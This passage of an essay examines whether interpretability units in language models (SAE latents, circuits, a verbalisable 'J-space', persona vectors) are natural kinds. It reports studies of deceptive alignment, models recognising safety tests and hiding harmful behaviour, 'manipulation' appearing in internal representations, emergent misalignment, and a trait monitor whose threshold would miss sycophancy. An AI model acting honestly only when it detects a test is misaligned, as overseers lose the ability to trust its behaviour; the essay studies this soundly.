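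Stable latents also mattered more to the network. The researchers removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. When they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing the stable latents did much more damage to its next-word predictions. This is causal evidence, but it concerns groups of latents and doesn't show that each stable latent has a distinct role. The two groups also differed in content. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

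Many unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same structure. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs can both find the plane but learn different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents from different seeds also occupied much the same region of the layer in GPT-2. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent.

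A latent can recur in SAEs trained with different seeds without being a kind. If formal style and legal subject matter always occurred together in the training data, the training objective would favour merging them into one latent, whatever the seed. That latent would be stable even though it combined two distinct properties.

### Can better training fix this?

Training on more data makes latents more stable, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens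 to 29% at 50 million, but reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Two SAEs can therefore each preserve most of the information in a layer while sharing hardly any latents. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same latents as one trained on all of it as the amount of data increases. One condition is that every dictionary that achieves the lowest possible error and penalty contains the same latents. The experiments with different seeds call this condition into question, and the theorem can't settle whether it holds because it assumes it.

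The choice of SAE makes a larger difference. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with the original penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. But the more stable SAE explained less of the variation in GPT-2's activations, 83% compared with 89%. Pooling may avoid this trade-off. The researchers collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used those most likely to recur as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE had few unstable latents and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

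Other groups have proposed tying latents to examples in the data, or training SAEs on text that the model itself has written. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead constrains the SAE's own weights. Such methods can make SAEs more useful, but greater consistency is evidence about the network only if the method hasn't imposed it. Paulo and Belrose learned of a case where it probably had, in which another team matched latents between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using a public collection of SAEs. Its developers had started every SAE from the same random seed, which may be why the latents matched so well.

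### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge latents by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages, and the latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models whose weights were random, so the models had learned nothing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the latents scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from the trained version. The gap between the random and trained versions was wider for small models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh random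 noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

A random network still responds in a consistent way to each word, so an SAE can find a latent for "make" or "lion". The inputs this latent groups really are similar, but the similarity comes from the text, not from training. A high score is therefore evidence about similarity, not causality. Heap and colleagues did find one difference. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

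Recurrence across seeds is a better test in this respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing descriptions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* takes the comparison further with experiments on artificial and real data. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation. On real activations, the study compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept either the latents' directions or their activity patterns random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. These results don't show that the learned latents are arbitrary, but because the restricted versions did about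 as well, high scores on these tests can't be evidence that the learned latents are kinds.

### Steering and matches between models

The most striking evidence for SAEs comes from steering. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment by Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic, who asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally suggested walking. When the researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal value, the model suggested walking across a bridge. The latent changed the answer in a way that its label would lead us to expect. This is evidence about causality, which a high interpretability score doesn't provide.

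Ronge and colleagues reproduced steering with Llama 3.1, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features adds that steering often uses 5 to 10 times a latent's typical activation, so the results may not reflect how the model normally works. The parasite features found in Llama's arithmetic raise a similar doubt, since patching them changed the answers even though the model hardly needed them for addition. Steering at typical strengths, together with ablation, would be a fairer test.

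Gerasimov and colleagues note that other researchers have identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that different models' latents cover similar spaces even when the individual latents differ. Such matches suggest that SAEs detect something that doesn't depend on any one dictionary, but similar training data could explain them, as it could the convergence of whole layers. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether the same latents match equally well in networks with random weights.

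### The strong feature hypothesis

Some hopes for SAEs would fail if only a few of their latents were kinds. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model, so that safety researchers could verify, for instance, that it will never lie. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the assumption behind such plans the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network represents lies along some direction, so its whole computation consists of operations on these directions. Each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely.

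Smith accepts a weaker claim, that networks represent many interesting things along directions, and he thinks the evidence for it is good. He gives several reasons to doubt the stronger one:

- **Simple concepts are hard to define.** "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and it isn't clear whether a complete dictionary should contain "dog", "greyhound" or both.
- **Some variables have no meaning outside the calculation.** A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A latent that played this role in a network would be hard to understand from the text on which it is active.
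- **A system can act on information that it doesn't store anywhere.** The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search through many possible continuations. The program as a whole has this preference, but there may be no single quantity inside it that represents the reason.

Smith also points out that enlarging a dictionary, taken to its logical end, gives every item in the training data its own latent. Such a dictionary would be ideal by the SAE's training objective, because it would reconstruct each item perfectly with one active latent, but it would explain nothing about a new input.

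A supporter of SAEs could answer that no one has to build a dictionary that large, and that dividing inputs into narrow cases can still be useful. If a network treats all the inputs in a case alike, researchers can test one case at a time instead of every input. This is a fair defence of SAEs as tools, but a supporter who relies on it gives up the claim that the dictionary lists the network's own units.

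A safety team needs only the weaker claim to use a latent for deception to catch some deception, provided the latent passes tests of causality and works on new inputs. But the team needs something like the strong feature hypothesis to conclude that a model is honest because they found no such latent. The model might represent deception in another way, or its deception might result from many processes with no variable in common. The SAE might also have missed the feature, as the smaller one missed "make sure".

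### Is being rarely active evidence of being a sparse property?

We can learn almost nothing from the mere fact that a latent is rarely active, because the training ensures it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept 64 of them on each token, so the average latent was active on about 0.4% of tokens regardless of what the network had learned.

A better argument for looking at how often a direction is active is that mixtures of features tend to be active more often than single features. Suppose a layer contains 1,000 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs. A direction that mixes two of them is active on about 2% of inputs, and one that mixes all 1,000 is active on nearly every input. If superposition is roughly right, a direction that is rarely active and also helps to reconstruct the activations is less likely to be an arbitrary mixture.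 This is some evidence of similarity, because the inputs that activate it probably have something in common.

But this reasoning doesn't identify the right level of detail. "Fat giraffe" is active less often than "giraffe", and a latent for a single sentence is active less often than either, so preferring rarity alone would lead to ever narrower groupings. How often a direction is active also doesn't determine whether later layers use it, so rarity doesn't show that a direction has a causal role.

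Frequent activity doesn't count against a property either, as the example of mass showed. A network that forecasts the weather might use temperature on every input. An SAE trained on that network could easily have separate latents for frost and heatwaves, which are active less often, and none for temperature.

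## Are there kinds larger than a single direction?

An SAE describes a layer as a list of directions, which works well only if the network uses each direction separately. Researchers have found several structures that seem to involve more than one direction. From smallest to largest, they are curved features within a layer, circuits that run through several layers, a store of concepts that a language model can put into words, and character traits of a whole model. To count as a natural kind, each has to pass the same tests of intervention and generalisation as a single direction.

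### Circles and curves

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees (360/7) apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78).

No single direction captures this arrangement. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the horizontal axis. Adding the vertical axis separates them, but any other pair of axes in the same plane would work equally well. The plane and the circle on it are therefore better candidates for a real unit than either axis. The two coordinates also depend on each other, since a horizontal value of 1 requires a vertical value of 0, whereas two separate features, such as a text's language and its level of formality, could occur in almost any combination.

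An SAE could represent the circle with seven latents, one for each day. They would reconstruct the activations perfectly but leave out the order of the days, which a researcher could recover only by comparing all seven directions. The order matters for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" A model could answer by rotating Monday's point two steps around the circle, or about 103 degrees, and the same rotation would take Friday to Sunday. A description in terms of the latents would instead list seven unrelated facts, one for each starting day.

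Engels and colleagues tested the circle with questions of this kind. When they changed only a day's position on it, the model's answer tended to shift to match the new day. They found circles for days and months, and in more than one model. But GPT-2 has the weekday circle and gets most of these questions wrong, so finding a circle isn't enough to show that a model calculates with it. The seven points might also be separate labels that happen to lie in a ring. One test is to see where "late on Monday evening" falls. If the circle is real, the phrase should fall between Monday and Tuesday, which there would be no reason to expect from separate labels.

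Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a feature with many more values. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a language model needs to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for each character count and found that the averages lie along a curve winding through about six dimensions.

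A single direction could store the count, but the values would be crowded together. If no activation may be longer than 1, then 100 counts spaced evenly along a straight line from −1 to 1 are 0.02 apart. Around a circle of radius 1 they are 0.063 apart, about three times as far, which makes neighbouring counts easier to distinguish. A circle would put 100 next to 1, which a curve in more dimensions can avoid.

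SAE latents divide this curve into overlapping stretches, each active over a range of counts. This description is accurate, but it makes the next step look much more complicated than it is. The model compares the count with the line's width, which lies on a similar curve, and attention heads do this by rotating one curve against the other. With a single rotation, a head can detect that six characters remain, whether the line has 44 of 50 characters or 74 of 80. A researcher using the latents would have to explain each pair of stretches separately. Changing the model's position on the curve also changes whether it predicts a line break, so the curve has a causal role.

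### When are two circuits of the same type?

Circuits have parts in several layers, so it is harder to tell when two circuits belong to the same kind. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compares two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. The first completes sentences in which one of two names is repeated, like the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. Some of its attention heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and those later heads copy the other name. The second answers questions about the colour of one object in a list.

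About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. In the colour task, however, the heads that should have suppressed the wrong answers did little, and the model often named the colour of another object. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. They used what they had learned from the name task to repair the colour circuit, and a natural kind should support inferences like this.

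What a circuit's parts do and how they affect one another is a better guide to its type than which heads it uses. Shared heads can't define a type in general because separately trained models have no heads in common, and two circuits could also use the same heads for different jobs. Researchers can compare two circuits by using causal abstraction to test whether both match the same short algorithm.

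Induction heads show why the steps matter. A model could perform induction, such as favouring B after "A B C A", in two ways. In the first, an earlier head records at B's position that the preceding token was A, and the induction head attends to positions whose record matches the current token. In the second, the model finds the position of the earlier A and attends to the position after it. If a researcher changes the record at B from A to X, the first circuit no longer finds B, but the second is unaffected. Some findings about when models copy text may hold for both circuits, but findings about the record hold only for the first.

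A circuit that researchers find on one set of inputs may be part of a larger mechanism. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified components involved in answering multiple-choice questions, but those components did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that other parts of the model must be involved too. So the components may be a useful unit for one format without being the whole mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions.

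### A store of concepts that a model can put into words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic propose a much larger unit, the global workspace, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The idea comes from a theory in neuroscience, according to which many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace they can all use. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude by searching for concepts that the model is ready to mention, whether or not it does.

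Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of small changes. For one prompt, a table called a Jacobian gives the amount by which each number in the final layer would change if each number in an earlier layer increased slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is the activation at one position in the chosen layer, and h′ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J with the weights that convert the final layer's activation into token scores gives one direction per token. Pushing h along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

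The vocabulary contains more tokens than the layer has neurons, so sums of these directions could probably produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of non-negative multiples of a few directions, usually at most 25. This set has an unusual shape. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and a limit of one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. With a limit of two, it would be the whole plane.

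Many of the interventions swap one concept for another. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". On 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

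To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also located concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. In the first task below, Claude thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. In the second, it answers questions that have a hidden intermediate step.

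| What the researchers swapped | Success in naming an item | Success with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success means the new item was among the five most likely outputs in the first task, and the new answer was the most likely output in the second. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the first set of directions and 10–15% in the second, so a researcher who judged parts by how much of the activation they explained would have wrongly kept the part outside the J-space.

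### Uses that bypass the J-space

In other experiments, some tasks did not depend on the J-space. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

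The character count gives a similar result. When Claude only continued a text with lines of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model seems to represent the same content in more than one way, and findings about the representation it uses to report a count don't necessarily hold for the one it uses to break lines.

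The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments barely changed. With the directions removed, Claude did better on math problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because it had less need to keep intermediate results in the J-space.

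These results are similar to the earlier requirement that intelligence, to count as a real kind, should have properties the IQ test doesn't measure. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, which doesn't guarantee that a direction for saying "spider" will control a calculation about legs, or that the model can keep writing Spanish after the "Spanish" direction is removed.

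### What the lens selects for

Some of the J-space's other properties may come from the method. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. They then work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

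where a is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, ρ_τ, measures how similar the effect is at different later positions, and ρ_c measures how similar it is in different contexts.

Suppose a push along one direction raises a score by 3 in every context, while an equal push along another raises it by 5 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The second direction has the larger effect in each context, but its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it. A direction whose meaning depends heavily on context could therefore be important to the model and absent from the J-space. Ostrow and colleagues checked their analysis on small models trained on a task they had designed, where they could predict which directions the lens would rank highest.

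Under this formula, the lens searches for directions whose effects stay the same across contexts, so it already applies part of the inference test for natural kinds. This makes it a sensible way to look for candidates, but consistent effects across contexts are weaker evidence once the lens has chosen the directions. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the result is a workspace.

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Erik Hoel argues more broadly that the Anthropic researchers have reduced the workspace to reportability, and that reasoning and flexible use naturally accompany reportability. He mainly disputes the suggestion that such a workspace is relevant to consciousness, which is a separate question from whether the J-space is a kind. On the question of kinds, his objection doesn't explain why the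 swap from Spanish to French changes some uses of the language and leaves others intact. His criticism about the last few layers is stronger. The researchers exclude these layers from the workspace because the lens there mostly shows the next word, and they concede that they drew this boundary partly after seeing the results.

### One system or a collection?

Even if each lens direction has a real causal role, the directions may not form a larger kind together. Anthropic published several outside responses to the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, point out that the J-space has no units of its own, because it uses the same neurons as everything else in the layer. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin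 and colleagues distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream. In a stream, the current contents affect what can enter next, and shared mechanisms carry all of them to the rest of the model. The representations in a mere set might have little in common besides being accessible, some because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing.

Butlin and colleagues find some signs of a stream. Earlier contents shape later ones when Claude works through a sum, only a limited number of directions are active at once, and some attention heads copy lens directions more faithfully than others. They don't find this conclusive, partly because the results for the heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

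One experiment tested how far findings carry over within the set. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in questions that applied different functions to them, such as asking for a country's capital or its main language. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match the ones it uses. Either way, results from countries alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the results for numbers.

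The J-space also depends on how engineers divided text into tokens. Butlin and colleagues note that "sheepdog" may have no direction because it takes several tokens, while "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have one. The active directions can therefore outnumber the concepts they express. Dehaene and Naccache report that about 25 directions are active at a time, but that these seem to amount to only about six coherent ideas across the layers.

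Neel Nanda, who leads a language model research team at Google DeepMind, tried the method on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He found single Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" that became active on ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. He suspects that English-language models have something similar that the lens can't detect because no single token expresses it. If he is right, two models could share a concept that appears in the J-space of only one.

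Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. The translation experiments worked, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the results could reflect a direct association, such as one between France and Paris, instead of an intermediate step. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than the answer swap, which is better evidence of two steps.

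Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a sharply defined middle band of layers in which the lens directions keep a similar arrangement. Nanda saw less distinct bands in Qwen. Hoel cites someone else's early tests, in which several open models had no clear three-part structure, but warns that the tests were not an exact replication. For now, there is better evidence that models in general use some verbalisable directions in reasoning than that they share the same workspace layout.

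### Traits of the whole model

Researchers also describe entire models as honest, sycophantic or evil. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to such traits. They had a model answer questions under instructions to display a trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtracted the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made it display the trait. The projection of the activations onto this vector before an answer began also helped predict how strongly the answer would display the trait.

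A persona vector is a single direction, and so no larger than an SAE latent. The trait is a disposition of the whole model, and the vector is one direction that may underlie it. Adding the vector can produce the trait even if several directions underlie it. Suppose a model has one direction for flattery and another for agreeing with false claims. Flattering answers have activations of (4, 0) along the two directions, agreeing answers have (0, 2), and ordinary answers have (0, 0). If half the sycophantic examples are of each type, the persona vector is (2, 1), and adding it produces both behaviours. But a monitor that measures activation along this vector would give 8/√5 (about 3.6) for flattery and 2/√5 (about 0.9) for agreement. If its alarm threshold were 2, it would miss every answer that agreed with a false claim.

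A better test is to derive a vector from flattery alone and see whether it also affects agreement. Training experiments give similar evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Models trained on prompts that asked for insecure code for a class didn't do this. So the training seems to have changed something broader than a habit of writing bad code. Nanda suspects that a prominent direction represents this kind of general misalignment.

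Chen and colleagues found that traits overlap but are not identical. They trained models on various datasets and compared how far training shifted them along each trait's vector with how much their behaviour changed. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 when the vector and behaviour belonged to the same trait, and from 0.34 to 0.86 when they belonged to different traits. Each vector carries information about its own trait, but some of what it measures may be shared by several traits.

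A later paper, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026), suggests what the common part might be. Lu and her colleagues had three open models play hundreds of characters and found that the activations varied mainly with how closely the character resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities, and limiting movement in that direction reduced harmful answers to prompts that relied on role-play. This pattern held across models from different developers. "Departing from the assistant" may be a better candidate for a kind than "evil", though a model can also depart from its usual character in harmless ways.

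### The case for starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability should begin with large-scale characteristics such as honesty. They argue that a language model is a complex system with countless weak connections, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. They also note that removing whole layers often changes a model's behavior little, and that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

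The comparison with weather supports only some high-level descriptions. Air pressure is useful to meteorologists because, once they know it and a few similar quantities, the positions of individual molecules hardly matter to the forecast. To make the same case for a model's honesty, a researcher would have to show that, once we know how honest the model is and a few similar properties, the details of its circuits hardly matter to predicting its behavior. Showing that the model still works after losing a layer isn't enough, because the remaining layers can compensate (self-repair) and hide what the lost layer normally does.

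Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compressing a model into simple mechanisms loses the unusual cases in which risks often arise. This is a good argument against trusting a circuit that researchers have tested on only one type of prompt. But it applies at least as much to their own approach, since a single number for honesty compresses the model more drastically than a circuit does. They also reached their overall verdict, that interpretability had produced almost no returns, before the experiments on the J-space.

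### Beliefs, desires and behaviour

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes another high-level approach in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to explain models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Most current methods identify only concepts, but the concepts "nurse", "doctor" and "thank" don't determine who thanked whom, or whether the model believes that it happened or wants it to.

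The second distinction matters for safety. The Anthropic researchers report that "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens during some safety tests. These words could be part of a plan or of the model's judgment that someone else is being manipulative. A model may warn people about a dangerous outcome it believes is likely, but if it wants that outcome, it may try to bring it about.

Belief and desire might each be a kind if states with the same attitude had similar effects whatever their content. There is some evidence of internal states that work like beliefs about a particular subject. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could decode the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match. This suggests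 that the network uses the board information, which decoding alone would not show. But it doesn't show that the network would treat information about anything else in the same way.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that matching directions or circuits to beliefs and desires is too fragile on its own. They want researchers to combine such methods with severe tests of behaviour (tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail) in many realistic contexts. If a direction represents a desire to please the user, for instance, it should help predict what the model does both in customer service and in conversations about poetry. The case for behavioural evidence is strong because the categories of belief and desire are useful largely for predicting what people will do.

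Behaviour alone can't settle the matter, however. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Suppose two models pass every test of honesty, but one always reports what it represents as true, while the other does so only when it recognises a test. The label "honest" fits all the observed behaviour of both, yet they would behave differently whenever the second failed to recognise a test or wasn't being tested.

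The Anthropic researchers found signs of this difference in Claude. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens although the model's output didn't mention them, and removing the directions for these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the test had not revealed. Nanda finds the appearance of the words persuasive but is more cautious about the removal. He points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write such words, and what it writes early in an answer can affect what it does later.

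## Does a network have one correct decomposition?

Candidate units in a language model range from a single neuron that responds to French to a store of concepts that spans many layers, and several have passed intervention tests. Researchers could try to work out which candidates make up the network's correct decomposition, or they could drop the assumption that it has only one.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* doesn't take a clear position on whether a network has one correct decomposition. It describes the aim as breaking a network into parts and studying them in isolation to explain how networks generalise. The metaphor of carving a network at its joints suggests that the right parts exist regardless of what anyone wants to do with them. But the review asks how to carve "for the purposes of interpretability", which ties the division to a use. It also defines understanding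 partly by practical success, such as predicting or controlling a network's behaviour.

The review is more definite that the parts engineers built are not the right units. Attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Some representations seem to span several layers, yet experiments that edit single layers suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. These findings leave open whether there is a single better set of units.

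### The objection to one true decomposition

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers often assume a network has a single set of true features without defending the assumption. It cites a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, which refers to "the true, disentangled features" of a network. Researchers who make this assumption tend to see a problem when a larger SAE splits one latent into several, because at most one of the two dictionaries could list the true features. If there is no single true list, the split may not need fixing.

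Biologists work without a single list of mechanisms. One physiologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in a reflex, while another explains the firing by ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. The second mechanism is nested inside the first, and neither is more real. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's aim. Similarly, the best decomposition of a neural network for controlling its outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. The paper therefore recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. It acknowledges that some interpretability researchers already seem to think this way.

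The paper concludes that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it matches the network's unique real structure. If a decomposition keeps giving correct predictions for new inputs and new interventions, its parts support the kind of inferences that natural kinds are supposed to support. A realist can therefore accept the paper's standard and give up only the claim that the network's real structure is unique.

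Someone who denies that there is one true decomposition could mean any of the following:

- A network has real kinds at several levels.
- A single level allows several equally good divisions.
- Which division is right depends only on the interests of the people studying the network.

The biological examples and Schaffer's arguments for the scientific conception support the claim about levels. They don't show that an anatomist could divide a body into organs in many equally good ways, or that hearts are real only because doctors care about them.

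### Several levels, one good grouping

The small hand-built network that compares two pairs of numbers shows how these claims differ. Its first layer has four neurons. For the first pair, n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and n₃ and n₄ do the same for the second pair. The network has real units at two levels, because each neuron responds to one ordering of its pair, and n₁ and n₂ together indicate whether x₁ and x₂ differ.

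A rival division groups n₁ with n₃ and n₂ with n₄. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, n₁ + n₃ counts the pairs whose first number is larger, and n₂ + n₄ counts the pairs whose second number is larger. These counts add up to 1 exactly when one pair is "same" and the other is "different", so an algorithm that uses them gives the right answer for all 16 inputs.

An intervention shows the difference. Only n₂ is active on the input (0, 1, 0, 0), and only n₁ is active on (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying n₁ and n₃ from the second run into the first makes n₁ and n₂ both 1. The counts add up to 2, so the output should be 0 under the rival algorithm. But the network's gaps are 2 and 0, and it outputs 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02. The original grouping passes every test of this kind. A network can therefore have units at two levels without every higher-level grouping being equally good.

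In other cases, several divisions are equally good, such as the different pairs of axes for the plane that contains the circle of weekdays. Whether they are equally good doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A surveyor can likewise lay a grid over a field at any angle without changing the field's area.

Interests determine which questions people ask, and a realist can agree with that. A team looking for deception will study different parts of a model from a team that wants it to run faster. The claim that interests alone make a division correct is much stronger. It implies that grouping n₁ with n₃ would become correct once someone had a use for it, even though the network's output would still be 0.02.

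### What different accounts say about one direction

Philosophers disagree about what makes a grouping a natural kind, and the same feature can count as one under some accounts but not others. One example is a direction in a language model that tracks whether the input is in French. The model's activation along this direction is high on French text and low on other text, and increasing it makes the model more likely to continue in French.

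Essentialists hold that all and only the members of a kind share some property, usually an internal, microscopic one such as gold's 79 protons. The French direction fits this definition poorly. All the inputs that activate it have a high value along it, but that is how we picked them out. Corresponding directions in separately trained models needn't share any coefficients either, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. An essentialist could therefore recognise few, if any, kinds of feature that occur in more than one model. Many philosophers would count this against essentialism, because biological species don't seem to have essences either.

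Richard Boyd proposed that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties, none of them required, because some mechanism keeps the properties together. For the French direction, the cluster might include being active on French words, being active on French names in English text, and making French words more likely to come next. Training could be the mechanism. One French word is good evidence that the next will be French, so a model predicts words better if it makes French words more likely when it detects French. If so, we should expect the same cluster in other models trained on French text, though in some of them the direction might not be active on French names.

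But this verdict depends on the choice of mechanism. Carl Craver, a philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always involves some convention. The French directions in two models belong to the same kind if the mechanism is training. If the mechanism is instead the chain of weights that leads from reading French to writing it, they do so only when the two chains are alike, and Kim's question about jade arises again.

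On Muhammad Ali Khalidi's account, the properties of a kind are causally connected, so that having some of them leads to others, but no single mechanism has to maintain the cluster. A researcher would therefore ask what activity along the French direction causes. If it affects only the next word, the direction is a poor candidate for a kind, but further effects on punctuation and on which authors the model mentions would make it a better one.

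Khalidi's account can also divide what looked like one feature. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space changed the language the model reported but not the language it wrote in. By Khalidi's standard, the representation used for reporting and the one used for writing would probably be two kinds, even though both represent Spanish.

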